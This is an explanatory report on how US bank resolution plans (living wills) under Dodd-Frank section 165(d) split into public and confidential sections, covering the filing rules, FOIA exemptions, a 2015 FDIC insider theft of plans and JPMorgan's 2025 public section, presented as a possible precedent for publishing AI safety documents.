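# Public and confidential sections of bank resolution plans under the Dodd-Frank Act, and what they suggest for publishing AI safety documents

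## What is a living will, and why must large banks write one?

A living will is a plan that a large bank writes for its own failure. Regulators call it a resolution plan, where "resolution" means winding down or reorganising a failed financial firm. In the United States, section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in response to the 2008 financial crisis, requires large banks to write one. Since 2012, banks have filed these plans with the Federal Reserve Board, which supervises the companies that own banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks. According to the Federal Reserve's overview, each plan has a public section and a confidential one. The agencies also publish their own judgments of the plans, as in April 2016, when they found fault with those of five very large banks. Developers of advanced AI systems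 now face a similar choice about their safety documents, publishing some, removing passages from others and showing some only to authorities. Banks have dealt with this choice for longer, and their experience is a possible precedent for AI developers.

### How a large bank fails

A bank borrows money that it may have to repay tomorrow and lends it out for years. This works as long as its lenders expect to get their money back. Once enough of them doubt it, each has a reason to withdraw before the others do. The bank then has to raise cash by selling assets quickly, usually at falling prices, and the resulting losses give lenders more reason to doubt that it can repay them.

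The run on Continental Illinois, which collapsed in 1984, followed this course. According to the Cleveland Fed's *How Well Does Bankruptcy Work When Large Financial Firms Fail* (2011), its large creditors were uninsured, and a change in how regulators paid out on failed banks had left them unsure whether they would bear losses. That uncertainty led them to pull their funding.

When an ordinary company cannot pay its debts, it files for bankruptcy, and a court stops its creditors from collecting while it reorganises or sells its assets. A large financial firm's creditors are often other financial firms, which may fail too if their money is tied up. Many of the firm's assets are also contracts that the other side can cancel when the firm files for bankruptcy.

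Congress had in mind the case of Lehman Brothers, the New York investment bank that filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The group had 209 registered subsidiaries. Fleming and Sarkar (2014), in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, count more than $1 trillion of creditor claims in the United States alone and insolvency proceedings in over eighty jurisdictions. Bryan Marsal, who led the restructuring, complained that the filing "occurred with no planning", as The Independent reported. The filing cancelled some 900,000 derivatives contracts (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), including many on which the other side owed Lehman money. Marsal's firm, Alvarez & Marsal, estimated that the haste destroyed between $50 billion and $75 billion of value. The firm argued, in a report summarised by the ABA Journal, that with a few more weeks Lehman could have transferred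 or unwound its trades and sold assets before the bankruptcy pushed down their prices.

The estimate of $50 billion to $75 billion assumes that Lehman could have lasted a few more weeks. Harvey Miller, the firm's bankruptcy lawyer, disagreed. "We had no money," he told an audience at the University at Buffalo, as the university's newspaper reported in Fleischmann's *A view from inside the economic crisis* (2010). Lehman's brokerage arm did survive long enough for Barclays to buy it, but according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that litigated for Lehman, it needed emergency cash from the Federal Reserve to do so. The estimate therefore reflects what planning and emergency cash might have saved together. Fleming and Sarkar are more cautious about planning in their longer study, where they write that poor planning "may have substantially reduced" the value of the estate and that it contributed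 to many of the later disputes with creditors. It is also uncertain whether the bankruptcy caused the market turmoil that followed. The Cleveland Fed commentary holds that the evidence cannot settle whether the cause was the use of bankruptcy law or policy that ran against what markets expected.

Lehman's managers had not prepared for bankruptcy because they feared that word of any preparation would leak, frighten customers and lenders, and cause the bankruptcy, according to stories.finance's *Why Lehman Brothers Failed When It Did*. This is a good argument for requiring plans by law, quite apart from what the plans contain. Creditors may take fright if one bank drafts a bankruptcy plan voluntarily, but when every large bank has to file one on a fixed date, they learn nothing about a bank from the fact that it has a plan.

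### What section 165(d) requires

Congress responded to the problem of firms too big to fail in two ways, as Zhang (2026) recounts in the Iowa Law Review. It gave the FDIC "orderly liquidation authority", the power to take over such a firm, with emergency funding if necessary. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes this authority in *Financial Company Bankruptcies* as a regulatory alternative to bankruptcy. Congress also required large banks to write living wills, which are supposed to make ordinary bankruptcy workable so that the government does not need to use that authority.

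Section 165(d), which appears in the U.S. Code under *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, requires the largest firms to report "periodically" their plan for "rapid and orderly resolution in the event of material financial distress or failure". The plan must show how well the group's insured bank is protected from the risks of its other subsidiaries. It must also describe in full the group's ownership, assets, liabilities and contractual obligations, identify its major counterparties and the guarantees between parts of the group, and explain how to find out who holds the group's collateral. An administrator would want most of this information at the start of a bankruptcy. Congress left the two agencies to set the remaining requirements by joint rule.

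That rule, titled *Resolution Plans* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also defines the terms. A firm is in "material financial distress" if losses have used up its capital or probably will, if its assets are worth less than its debts, or if it cannot pay its debts as they come due in the normal course of business. A resolution is "rapid and orderly" if the firm can reorganise or liquidate under the Bankruptcy Code within a reasonable period and in a way that "substantially mitigates" the risk of serious harm to financial stability in the United States. The definition doesn't specify a number of days or a measure of harm, so much depends on the agencies' judgment.

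Most of the difficulty in writing a plan comes from two restrictions on what a bank may assume. The bank must allow for failing in a severe economic downturn, using economic conditions supplied by the Federal Reserve. It also may not rely on extraordinary support from any government to prevent its failure. The bank's board of directors must approve the plan before the bank submits it, though a foreign bank's board may delegate this.

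### Who files, and how often

The first joint rule, the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plans Required* (2011), covered bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with assets of $50 billion or more. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion (U.S. Code, amendment notes). It also let the Federal Reserve apply the requirement to companies with at least $100 billion if it judges that financial stability or the company's soundness calls for it. The Federal Reserve cited that power when it issued its copy of the current rule in 2019.

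The law also covers nonbank financial firms that the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators, has placed under Federal Reserve supervision. There are currently none, according to *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (Gould, 2026). Gould is the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks and sits on the FDIC's board. He used to draft living wills professionally and has become their most prominent critic among current officials.

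The 2019 rule sorts the filers into three groups. The top group contains the global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would most threaten the financial system. Eight G-SIBs are American.

| Filing group | Members | Interval | Type of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biennial filers | The eight American G-SIBs, and any nonbank firm under Federal Reserve supervision | Two years | Full and targeted, in turn |
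| Triennial full filers | Banks in Categories II and III, the next classes in the Federal Reserve's grading of large banks | Three years | Full and targeted, in turn |
| Triennial reduced filers | All other covered firms, chiefly foreign banks with smaller American operations | Three years | Reduced |

A *full plan* contains everything the rule requires. Its main part is a strategic analysis of what the bank would do, how long each step would take, what cash and capital each part of the group would need, and which weaknesses could get in the way. The bank also describes its structure. It must match its "critical operations" (those whose failure would threaten American financial stability) to its "material entities" (the subsidiaries and foreign offices that matter to those operations, to its core business lines or to the resolution itself). It also lists its main computer systems and the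 payment and clearing systems it belongs to.

In a *targeted plan*, the bank updates the core of this material, which covers capital, liquidity and any plan to rebuild the group's capital. It also reports what has changed since its last plan and answers any specific questions the agencies have sent at least twelve months ahead. A *reduced plan* covers only changes to the bank or its strategy. A bank that is new to any of the groups files a full plan first.

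Full and targeted plans alternate, so a G-SIB files a full plan only every four years, and a triennial full filer every six. The G-SIBs filed targeted plans in 2025 and must file full ones in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch, But Not A Lower Bar*. Between filings, the agencies may require an update, and a bank must notify them within 45 days of a material merger or a fundamental change of strategy.

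The original schedule was much faster. In 2012 the agencies wanted a plan every year, but by Gould's account they moved the 2013 deadline from July to October, told the banks to skip 2014, and received the next plans in July 2015. Many banks still file. The agencies reviewed July 2025 plans from the eight G-SIBs and 56 foreign banks, according to the FDIC and Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). Letters to another 15 organisations, which had filed in October 2025, followed in September 2026, as the title of the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations* (2026) indicates.

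### How the agencies judge a plan

Under the statute, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC review whether a plan "is not credible or would not facilitate an orderly resolution" under the Bankruptcy Code. Either fault is enough to fail the plan. The rule does not define "credible". A plan fails only if both agencies make this finding, which is called a *joint determination*.

When the agencies do make that finding, they must name the plan's deficiencies. A *deficiency* is a weakness that both agencies think could, alone or together with others, undermine the feasibility of the plan. A *shortcoming* is a weakness or gap that raises questions about feasibility but that the two agencies do not both class as a deficiency. So if the FDIC sees a deficiency and the Federal Reserve sees something milder, the bank can receive at most a shortcoming.

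Only a deficiency starts a deadline. A shortcoming carries no penalty, but if the bank has not dealt with it by the next plan, the agencies may treat it as a deficiency. They can also call a weakness a deficiency the first time they raise it. Gould objects that the agencies invented the term "shortcoming" and use it to push banks beyond what the law demands. He is right that section 165(d) mentions only deficiencies, but without the milder category the agencies would have to choose between failing a plan and letting a doubtful point pass without formal comment.

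The agencies normally have twelve months to send each bank a written judgment, its *feedback letter*, which lists any deficiencies and shortcomings or confirms that there are none. If they find deficiencies, these steps follow:

1. The agencies notify the bank in writing and identify each deficiency.
2. The bank submits a revised plan, normally within 90 days, though the agencies may shorten or extend the period. It has to explain its revisions, any changes it proposes to its business or corporate structure, and why the new plan is credible.
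3. If the bank misses the deadline, or both agencies find the revision inadequate, they may impose stricter requirements for capital, leverage or liquidity, or restrict the growth, activities or operations of the bank or a subsidiary. These measures lapse once the agencies accept a revised plan.
4. If the bank has still not cured the deficiencies two years after the agencies decided on those measures, they may order it to sell assets or operations. They must first consult the Financial Stability Oversight Council and find the sale necessary for an orderly bankruptcy.

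The law allows but does not require the agencies to take steps 3 and 4, and they must act jointly, so a disagreement between them at any point stops the process. A forced sale can come only more than two years after the first notice, because the two-year period starts when the agencies decide on the stricter measures in step 3. The threat has still affected banks. Gould, who dislikes the system, says that banks treated the agencies' supposedly non-binding guidance as binding, partly because they could be broken up.

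Under section 165(d), a living will does not bind the bankruptcy court, receiver or other authority that resolves a failed bank. A court can ignore the plan altogether and respond to the creditors and markets it faces at the time. Congress also ruled out a "private right of action", so private parties cannot sue based on a plan. A bondholder who lent money relying on the strategy in a bank's public section has no claim under the Act if the bank does something else. The joint rule also bars private lawsuits based on what the agencies do about a plan. Only the two agencies can enforce the requirements, so an outsider who thinks a plan is poor cannot force anyone to fix it.

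### The separate plan for the insured bank

Large deposit-taking banks file a second document that often goes by the same name. The section 165(d) plan covers the whole group and assumes bankruptcy, in which the company's own management has a role. The insured-bank plan covers only the bank that holds the deposits, which cannot go through bankruptcy, so the FDIC takes it over as receiver. The FDIC requires this plan under its own rule, 12 CFR 360.10, and no statute explicitly mentions it. According to the 2023 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the plan is meant to let the FDIC give depositors access to their insured money within one business day, or two if the bank fails on a day other than a Friday. Banks with at least $100 billion in assets must submit a plan, and those with $50 billion to $100 billion must submit a lighter "informational filing", according to the FDIC's *Resolution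 Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions*. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to exempt the smaller group from filing, which would cover 16 of the 48 banks that now file, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026).

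## Which parts of a plan are published, which stay confidential, and who decides?

The joint rule lists what belongs in the public section of a living will. For a full or targeted plan, that section is an executive summary covering eleven topics, and for a reduced plan it is a shorter summary covering four. As of 9 July 2026, the eleven topics in the Code of Federal Regulations were still the ones that the Federal Reserve and FDIC issued in November 2011. The bank puts the rest of its plan in the confidential section. That section's secrecy depends largely on exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets anyone request records from a federal agency.

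### The public topics

The table compares the public lists in section 243.11 of the Federal Reserve's copy of the rule with the requirements for a full plan in section 243.5. The first eleven rows are the public topics, in the rule's order. The last five are subjects that a full plan must cover but that are on neither public list.

| Subject | What a full plan must contain | Public section of a full or targeted plan | Public section of a reduced plan |
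|---|---|---|---|
| Material entities | A list showing who owns each one, where it is, its licences and its key managers | Names | Names |
| Core business lines | The subsidiaries, assets and liabilities behind each line | Description | Description |
| Finances | A balance sheet for the parent company alone, a schedule covering each material entity, and liabilities by type and amount | Assets, liabilities, capital and major funding sources, for the group or its segments | Not required |
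| Derivatives and hedging | How the bank books its trades, its material hedges by subsidiary, and how it sets exposure limits | Description | Not required |
| Payment, clearing and settlement systems | Each important system, matched to the subsidiaries and operations that use it | List of material memberships | Not required |
| Foreign operations | For an American bank, the same information as for its domestic operations | Description | Not required |
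| Supervisors | Authorities with significant powers over the bank, foreign resolution authorities, and contact details | Names of the material ones | Not required |
| Officers | The senior official responsible for the plan, and managers of material entities | Names of the principal officers | Names of the principal officers |
| Governance of planning | Policies, internal controls, reports to the board, and results of any practice exercises | Description of structure and processes | Not required |
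| Information systems | An inventory with owners and licences, what the systems can produce in time, their gaps, and a timetable for repairs | Description of material systems | Not required |
| Resolution strategy | Assumptions, specific actions, timing, and the cash and capital that each material entity would need | High-level description, including the range of possible buyers | High-level description, with the legal regime for each material entity |
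| Critical operations | Each operation, matched to the subsidiaries behind it | Not listed | Not listed |
| Major counterparties | Their identities, and whether the failure of each would endanger the bank | Not listed | Not listed |
| Links within the group | Shared staff, systems, funding and guarantees, matched to subsidiaries | Not listed | Not listed |
| Collateral | How the bank finds out to whom it has pledged collateral, who holds it and where | Not listed | Not listed |
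| Weaknesses in the plan | Obstacles to carrying it out, remedies, and a timetable | Not listed | Not listed |

Much of the confidential material is what the rule calls mapping, which identifies the subsidiary that each business, asset or computer system belongs to. The public lists leave out nearly all of it. A bank must publish the names of its main subsidiaries and describe its main businesses, but it need not say which subsidiary runs which business or which subsidiaries guarantee each other's debts. Those links affect how far trouble in one part of the group spreads, and a reader cannot work them out from the names alone.

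The lists also omit the obstacles to the plan that the bank itself has found. An outsider judging whether the plan would work would probably look at these first. The bank must describe them to the agencies, along with what it is doing about them, but the rule does not require it to publish any of this.

Some of the omissions have an obvious reason. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's report *The FDIC's Controls for Mitigating the Risk of an Unauthorized Release* (2016) lists sensitive information that the plans can include: the location of data centres, personal information about employees, agreements with critical suppliers, a list of critical operations, and what the bank would or would not do to support its clients under stress. Criminals or foreign intelligence services could use some of this. Clients who read that a bank would not support them in a crisis might also leave at the first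 sign of one.

### "Material to an understanding of the covered company"

The bank has to cover each public topic only "to the extent material to an understanding of the covered company", meaning the bank that files the plan. It can therefore leave out a topic that hardly matters to its business. A bank with almost no derivatives, for example, has little reason to describe them.

The qualifier also sets the purpose of the public section, which is to help readers understand the company. The bank could therefore reasonably leave out a detail that adds little to that understanding, even if the whole strategy might depend on it. One example is how many days a subsidiary could pay its bills after its parent filed for bankruptcy.

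When the Federal Reserve and FDIC explained the rule in 2011, they wrote that the public section should be detailed enough for the public to understand the bank's business, but that it can be "high level in nature and based on publicly available information". A bank can therefore comply by summarising what it has already told its shareholders.

A full plan has two executive summaries. The public one follows the list of eleven topics. Section 243.5 requires another, which describes the key elements of the strategy, what has changed since the last plan (including changes made in response to the agencies' feedback), and what the bank has done to fix weaknesses. Of these, the public list requires only an outline of the strategy.

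The two shorter types of plan, targeted and reduced, are mainly updates, but the public section of a targeted plan must still cover all eleven topics, and that of a reduced plan must describe the business again. The public therefore gets a fresh summary each time, while the agencies can look up older details in earlier filings. The public section of a reduced plan still provides much less, since its four required topics include no financial information.

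### Who draws the line

The agencies chose the public topics, but the bank divides its own plan into public and confidential sections. Under section 243.11, it must "segregate and separately identify" the public section. The bank decides how much to write under each heading, and so makes the first judgment about what is material. The rule has no step for the agencies to approve the division before the public section appears.

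A bank that left a material topic out of its public summary would violate the rule, and the Federal Reserve can use its general enforcement powers against any violation after consulting the FDIC. A finding of deficiency is poorly suited to this case because it concerns whether the plan is feasible, and a plan can be feasible even if its public summary lacks detail.

Under the rule, no bank can ask the agencies to waive the public section. Banks outside the top filing group can request a waiver for some other content of a full plan, once per plan and at least 18 months before it is due, but not for the core material on capital and liquidity.

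In a waiver request, the bank publicly lists the requirements it wants to avoid and confidentially explains why it should not have to meet them. A bank that asks to skip the required process for identifying critical operations also says publicly that it is asking, but gives its reasons only to the agencies. Outsiders therefore cannot check the bank's argument in either case.

### What banks wanted in 2011

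The Federal Reserve and FDIC received 22 comment letters on their proposed rule, and commenters often raised confidentiality. According to the agencies, commenters argued that the plans would contain sensitive business information and that disclosing it would significantly harm the banks' competitiveness. They feared that FOIA would force the agencies to release this information, and most asked the agencies to treat the plans as exempt.

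They also wanted the agencies to classify the material as confidential supervisory information, which neither a bank nor its supervisor may normally disclose. They asked for procedures to prevent leaks when the agencies shared plans with other regulators, including those in a foreign bank's home country.

The agencies accepted most of the reasoning. They agreed that the rule called for "highly detailed, internal proprietary information" that companies do not customarily publish. They also argued that releasing it would reduce the quality and extent of what banks told them, and could hamper their efforts to prepare for an orderly failure. No bank had yet filed a plan under the rule, so this was a prediction. It is plausible because, although a bank has to file a plan either way, it has some choice in how frankly it describes its weaknesses.

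The agencies also pointed to section 112(d)(5)(A) of the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires them to "maintain the confidentiality" of information that companies submit under the part of the Act that includes section 165(d). They expected "large portions" of the plans to qualify for two FOIA exemptions, one for commercial information and one for bank supervision.

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC divided each plan into a public section and a confidential one instead of exempting whole plans from disclosure. They reasoned that some of the required details were already public or not sensitive, and that the public should have them. They would decide which confidential passages FOIA protects only "if and when" somebody requested a plan, and would then also decide whether they could separate any releasable passages from the protected ones.

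The banks therefore got less certainty than they asked for. The rule's confidentiality provisions still refer to the FOIA exemptions and the agencies' own disclosure rules. They don't classify the plans as confidential supervisory information, and they contain no procedures against leaks.

### The two exemptions

Exemption 4 of FOIA covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtains from a person or company. A bank that wants this protection may request confidential treatment, and in 2011 the agencies told banks to give reasons for such requests.

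Exemption 4 has become easier to use since then. For decades, federal courts generally asked whether disclosure was likely to cause substantial competitive harm, and the commenters of 2011 argued in the same terms. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which arose from a South Dakota newspaper's request to the Department of Agriculture for data on food stamp payments to individual shops. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

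The confidential section of a living will seems to meet both conditions. The agencies noted in 2011 that banks do not normally publish this kind of information, and the rule assures banks of confidential treatment. After *Argus Leader*, a journalist or researcher would find it harder to obtain a passage by arguing that its release would not harm the bank competitively.

Exemption 8 covers material contained in or related to reports on a financial institution's examination, operations or condition that are prepared for its supervisor's use. A living will comes close to fitting this description, because a bank writes it for its supervisors to review. The exemption's wording has no test of competitive harm, and it applies regardless of the bank's wishes. The agencies could therefore try to withhold a passage as supervisory material even if a requester showed that it was commercially harmless.

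The agencies promise to keep the confidential section confidential only "to the extent permitted by law", because a regulation cannot override a statute. If a requester sued under FOIA and a court found that no exemption covered a passage, the agencies would have to release it. The same phrase qualifies a legal privilege provision that lets a bank include its lawyers' advice in a plan without losing the right to withhold that advice from opponents in court.

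Under the Federal Reserve's disclosure rules, in the copy posted by CustomsMobile, a request for confidential treatment based on the commercial exemption generally expires ten years after the filing, unless the company justifies a longer period. A request filed with a plan in July 2025 would therefore expire in July 2035. The plan would not automatically become public then, because somebody would still have to ask for it and the supervisory exemption might still apply. The rules also require a company to mark confidential material and separate it from the rest. If the company fails to separate it, the Federal Reserve may release the material without telling the company first.

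In June 2026 the FDIC proposed changes to its own disclosure rules, which the joint rule relies on. According to its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Disclosure of Information* (2026), the changes would simplify how it handles disclosure under FOIA and give insured banks more freedom to share confidential supervisory information for business purposes. That month the FDIC also proposed to abolish the public section of the plans that insured banks submit under a separate FDIC rule, so that they would submit only a confidential filing, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains in *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions*. The public section of the section 165(d) plan would remain in place.

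### The theft of plans from the FDIC

The legal protections depend on the agencies keeping the files safe. In September 2015, an FDIC employee took parts of several plans with her when she left.

*Former Senior Employee at FDIC Convicted of Embezzling Confidential Documents*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, describes the case of Allison Aytes. She worked in the New York branch of the FDIC's Office of Complex Financial Institutions, which reviewed banks' resolution plans, also called living wills. In August 2015 she used her office computer to apply for jobs at banks that had filed living wills. On 26 August someone contacted her about a possible position at one of them, and the next day she logged on to a secure database and printed information from that bank's living will. She resigned on 16 September, and on her last day she copied files to USB drives,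 including living wills of banks where she had been looking for work.

FDIC staff noticed the copying on 29 September while using software that monitors the movement of sensitive data. The FDIC had changed the software only that month to detect downloads to portable devices, according to American Banker's *Former FDIC analyst found guilty of stealing living will data*. Law enforcement officers recovered a USB device with parts of three plans and a paper copy of the executive summary of a fourth. The FDIC notified the four banks in early October. Aytes had left the agency by then, and investigators learned that she had interviewed with two of the four banks after resigning. A federal jury in Brooklyn convicted her in December 2018 on two counts of theft of government property, which carried up to 20 years in prison.

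She had copied the executive summary and the description of the resolution strategy from each of the three plans on the device, but not the supporting appendices. These sections are probably the most useful for understanding a bank quickly. The rule requires every bank to publish a summary of its plan and an outline of its strategy, but the FDIC Office of Inspector General still classed the versions she took as sensitive, which shows how much the public version leaves out.

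The inspector general's auditors traced the theft to several failures inside the FDIC. The office's policy banned staff from storing plans on portable devices, but the technical control meant to enforce this did not work. Some employees could open plans they did not need for their jobs. Staff could also keep copies outside the official filing system, so managers could not reliably review who had access to a plan or revoke it. The office also could not monitor every download from the official system.

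The auditors also found that there had been signs before the theft that the employee posed a heightened risk and might not have been suited to such sensitive work. The FDIC had begun to set up a programme for spotting such risks among its staff, but the work stalled in the autumn of 2015. The inspector general had also audited the protection of living wills in July 2014 and made seven recommendations. The FDIC acted on all seven, but the theft then exposed further weaknesses.

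In a separate inquiry, the FDIC Office of Inspector General counted this as one of eight cases in late 2015 and early 2016 in which departing employees improperly took sensitive information. The other seven involved personal data such as Social Security numbers.

An authorised reader took the files, apparently to gain an advantage in her job search, so we can learn little from the case about how well the FDIC could resist outside hackers. It does show that a ban on copying gives little protection if the software fails to enforce it, and that an agency loses control of a document once its staff can store copies wherever they like. The banks could do nothing about either problem, because they had to hand over their plans and then depended on the FDIC's internal security.

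After the theft, the office restricted access to the plans, reviewed that access more often and began to check what employees printed. The auditors could not test whether these measures worked, because the office had not yet written procedures for them. They made six new recommendations, including an FDIC-wide programme to detect insider threats, and the FDIC's management accepted all six. The auditors also cautioned that no controls can be certain to stop a trusted employee who is determined to get around them. The risk grows with the number of people who can read a plan, and the joint rule extends access beyond the two agencies by requiring the Federal Reserve to give plans to the Financial Stability Oversight Council on request.

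## How much does a public section tell a reader?

In 2025 the agencies posted the public sections of 79 living wills. *Federal Reserve Board and FDIC release public sections of resolution plans* (Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2025) covers the first 64, posted on 5 August, of which eight came from the American G-SIBs and 56 from foreign banks. The same release included the public sections of 12 insured-bank plans. On 23 October the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2025) posted another 15, five from American banks and ten from foreign ones. RegReport's *Public parts of ‘living wills’ for 15 large domestic, foreign banking companies* (2025) lists the banks, including American Express, PNC, Barclays and Deutsche Bank. The agencies also posted a summary of an interim update from Capital One, which had recently bought the credit card company Discover and had until July 2026 to file a full plan.

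The agencies post the public sections well before they judge the plans. They posted the August batch five weeks after the filing deadline but gave feedback on those plans only in 2026. Until then, readers had only each bank's own account of whether its plan would work.

### JPMorgan Chase's plan for its own failure

JPMorgan Chase had $4.0 trillion in assets at the end of 2024. The public section of its July 2025 plan, JPMorganChase (2025), runs to just over 100 pages before the glossary. In about 40 of them, the bank argues that it could fail in an orderly way. Another 14 contain answers to frequently asked questions, and the rest describe its businesses, finances and management. The previous version, JPMorganChase (2023), was about 20 pages longer.

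Complete plans can run to thousands of pages for large firms in general, according to an older American Banker article, *Regulators Publish Public Living Wills for Nonbank SIFIs, Smaller Banks*. If JPMorgan's plan had 2,000 pages, the public would see about one page in twenty.

JPMorgan's strategy is a "single point of entry", in which only the parent company goes bankrupt and its main subsidiaries stay open. The public section describes these steps:

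1. When the group's capital or cash falls to a set level, the parent's board meets over a weekend to vote on bankruptcy. The parent passes nearly all its remaining assets, apart from its shares in the main bank and a few other items, to a holding company within the group that has no outside debt.
2. The parent files for bankruptcy. It asks the court to let it move the holding company and the main bank to a new company, which a trust owns for the benefit of the parent's creditors.
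3. The court has to approve this, or an alternative that gives the parent's guarantees a higher priority, within 48 hours or by 5 p.m. on the first business day, whichever is later. If it does not, trading partners may be able to cancel their derivatives contracts with the subsidiaries.
4. The holding company sends money to any main subsidiary that runs short. A contract that the group signed in advance obliges it to do so.
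5. The group sells some businesses and winds down most of its trading, including nearly all its significant derivatives positions within 24 months.
6. The trust sells shares in the new company to the public, gives them to the parent's creditors, or sells more businesses and pays the creditors from the proceeds.

The court deadline is meant to prevent the mass cancellations that followed Lehman's bankruptcy. JPMorgan has already drafted the court papers it would need.

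The company estimates that its main bank would end up with about 45% fewer assets, and its trading subsidiaries with over 85% fewer on average. The remaining company would resemble a "large, regional bank group" that mostly serves households and businesses. Investors can also learn from this account that the parent's shareholders and creditors would bear the losses. Lenders to the main subsidiaries should get their money back if the plan works.

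The plan depends heavily on the parent's directors filing for bankruptcy while the group still has enough cash to keep the subsidiaries running. JPMorgan has set levels of capital and liquidity that trigger each stage, but the public section explains how these triggers work without giving the levels. JPMorgan has a good reason to keep them private, because lenders who knew when the parent would file would try to withdraw their money before then. But without the levels, an outsider cannot tell whether the parent would file early enough.

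### Subsidiaries, buyers and obstacles

JPMorgan names 19 material entities, of which 13 are companies and six are foreign branches of its main bank. A table gives the location and role of each, from the parent in Delaware to a service company in India that runs data processing and call centres for the group.

The public section also describes links within the group, which are not on the rule's list of public topics. The main bank provides most of the critical services that the subsidiaries share, holds most of the contracts with outside suppliers of those services, and is the central counterparty when subsidiaries trade derivatives with each other. The Indian company has enough cash and liquid assets to cover about six months of expenses. The rule would probably let a bank leave out a detail like this.

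JPMorgan has identified 21 businesses it could sell in a crisis. Its forecast assumes it sells five of them, including its asset management business and private bank, but does not rely on the proceeds to keep the subsidiaries funded. JPMorgan describes the possible buyers by type, such as regional banks, insurers and hedge funds.

The bank discusses several obstacles in general terms. Creditors might sue to stop the parent from passing its assets down. Payment and clearing systems might demand more money or shut the bank out. Foreign regulators might stop local subsidiaries from sending cash abroad, and the bank assumes in its plan that they would, to some extent. At the agencies' request, JPMorgan also worked with local lawyers to list every approval it would need from foreign regulators and what could go wrong in getting each one. The public section mentions this work but does not describe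 the specific problems the lawyers found.

### Capital and liquidity

At the end of 2024, JPMorgan had $547 billion in "total loss-absorbing capacity", which consists of its capital and of long-term debt that can be written down or turned into shares if the parent fails. Its high-quality liquid assets, mostly central bank deposits and government bonds, averaged $861 billion over the last three months of the year. The standard regulatory test requires a bank to hold enough of these assets to cover its net cash outflows over 30 days of severe stress. For JPMorgan, those outflows would have been $764 billion, so it held 113% of the required amount.

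A reader can combine such figures to estimate roughly how large a run a bank could meet without borrowing. JPMorgan had $2.4 trillion in deposits and estimated that $1.4 trillion of that was uninsured, about as much as all the cash and marketable securities it had available. Uninsured depositors are unlikely to leave all at once, and the bank argues that most of this money comes from clients who need their accounts for daily business.

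In a bankruptcy, it matters more whether each subsidiary would have enough liquidity. JPMorgan calculates a subsidiary's liquidity need by adding the minimum it needs to operate without disruption to the largest cumulative net cash outflow the bank forecasts for it. The pages on liquidity give this formula but not the results for each subsidiary. The failure scenario behind the forecasts is also hard to judge, because the bank names the five companies in the group that would suffer material losses but describes those losses as "extraordinary and severe" without giving an amount.

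### What an outsider can check

| Statement in JPMorgan's public section | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| The group has 19 material entities | Partly. Company registers show that the companies exist, but the bank decides which ones are material. |
| Liquid assets were 113% of the requirement | Yes. The bank publishes separate reports on this ratio. |
| Deposits, borrowing and derivatives had the stated totals | Yes. The annual report covers the same subjects, and the public section gives page references to it. |
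| The agencies found one shortcoming in the 2023 plan | Yes. The public section links to their letter. |
| The bank has dealt with that shortcoming | Only through the agencies' next feedback letter. |
| Every main subsidiary would have enough capital and cash | No. This rests on the bank's own forecasts. |
| The bank could wind down nearly all its significant derivatives positions in 24 months | No. This rests on the bank's own model. |
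| Buyers would come forward in a crisis | No. The bank relies on its own reviews of possible buyers. |
| Creditors' lawsuits would fail | No. A lawyer could assess the outline of the argument, but a court would decide. |

An outsider can check most of what JPMorgan reports about its present condition, but very little of what it predicts about its failure. The shortcoming from 2023 is an example. The agencies found that the bank could not update its forecasts, including the one for winding down derivatives, quickly enough when market conditions changed. JPMorgan lists the improvements it has made since then, but a reader who cannot see the forecasts cannot tell whether they are now good enough.

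The agencies can check more than a public reader can because they see the confidential section, but even they cannot know whether the strategy would work. When they prepared their 2019 guidance for the eight American G-SIBs, industry commenters asked them to acknowledge single point of entry as a credible strategy. The Federal Reserve and FDIC (2019) replied that they did not prefer any strategy and that this one was "untested". Publishing JPMorgan's whole plan would therefore remove only part of a reader's uncertainty.

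### How public sections grew

The first banks filed their plans in July 2012. They had to outline their resolution strategies in the public sections, but they did not have to describe what would be left of each bank afterwards.

The agencies demanded more for the July 2015 plans. According to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)*, each of the largest banks had to explain how its strategy would limit the damage to the financial system, what the bank would look like after resolution, and what it was doing to make an orderly bankruptcy easier. The agencies also asked for more detail on each material entity, including its business, its links to the others, and a general indication of where its capital and liquidity came from. The instructions applied to twelve large firms, according to FindKnowDo's *Federal Banking Regulators Post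 Public Segments of Resolution Plans*, and the agencies posted the firms' public sections before they finished reviewing the plans.

Much of the useful material in JPMorgan's 2025 public section meets these demands, including the descriptions of the smaller bank that would remain and of the links between subsidiaries. The agencies obtained this extra detail through instructions to the banks, without changing the rule's list of public topics. That was quicker than amending the rule, but it makes the extra detail less certain to last. The 2019 guidance, which gathered the earlier instructions into one document and superseded any it left out, does not have the force of law, so the agencies could ask for less in future without amending the rule.

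The expansion also applied only to the largest banks. The public section of a reduced plan still has to cover only four topics. JPMorgan spends about 30 pages on its funding, derivatives, payment systems, information systems and other financial matters, all of which a reduced filer can leave out. Foreign banks wrote 66 of the 79 public sections the agencies released in 2025, so the number of documents is a poor measure of how much the public learned.

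### Public sections as research data

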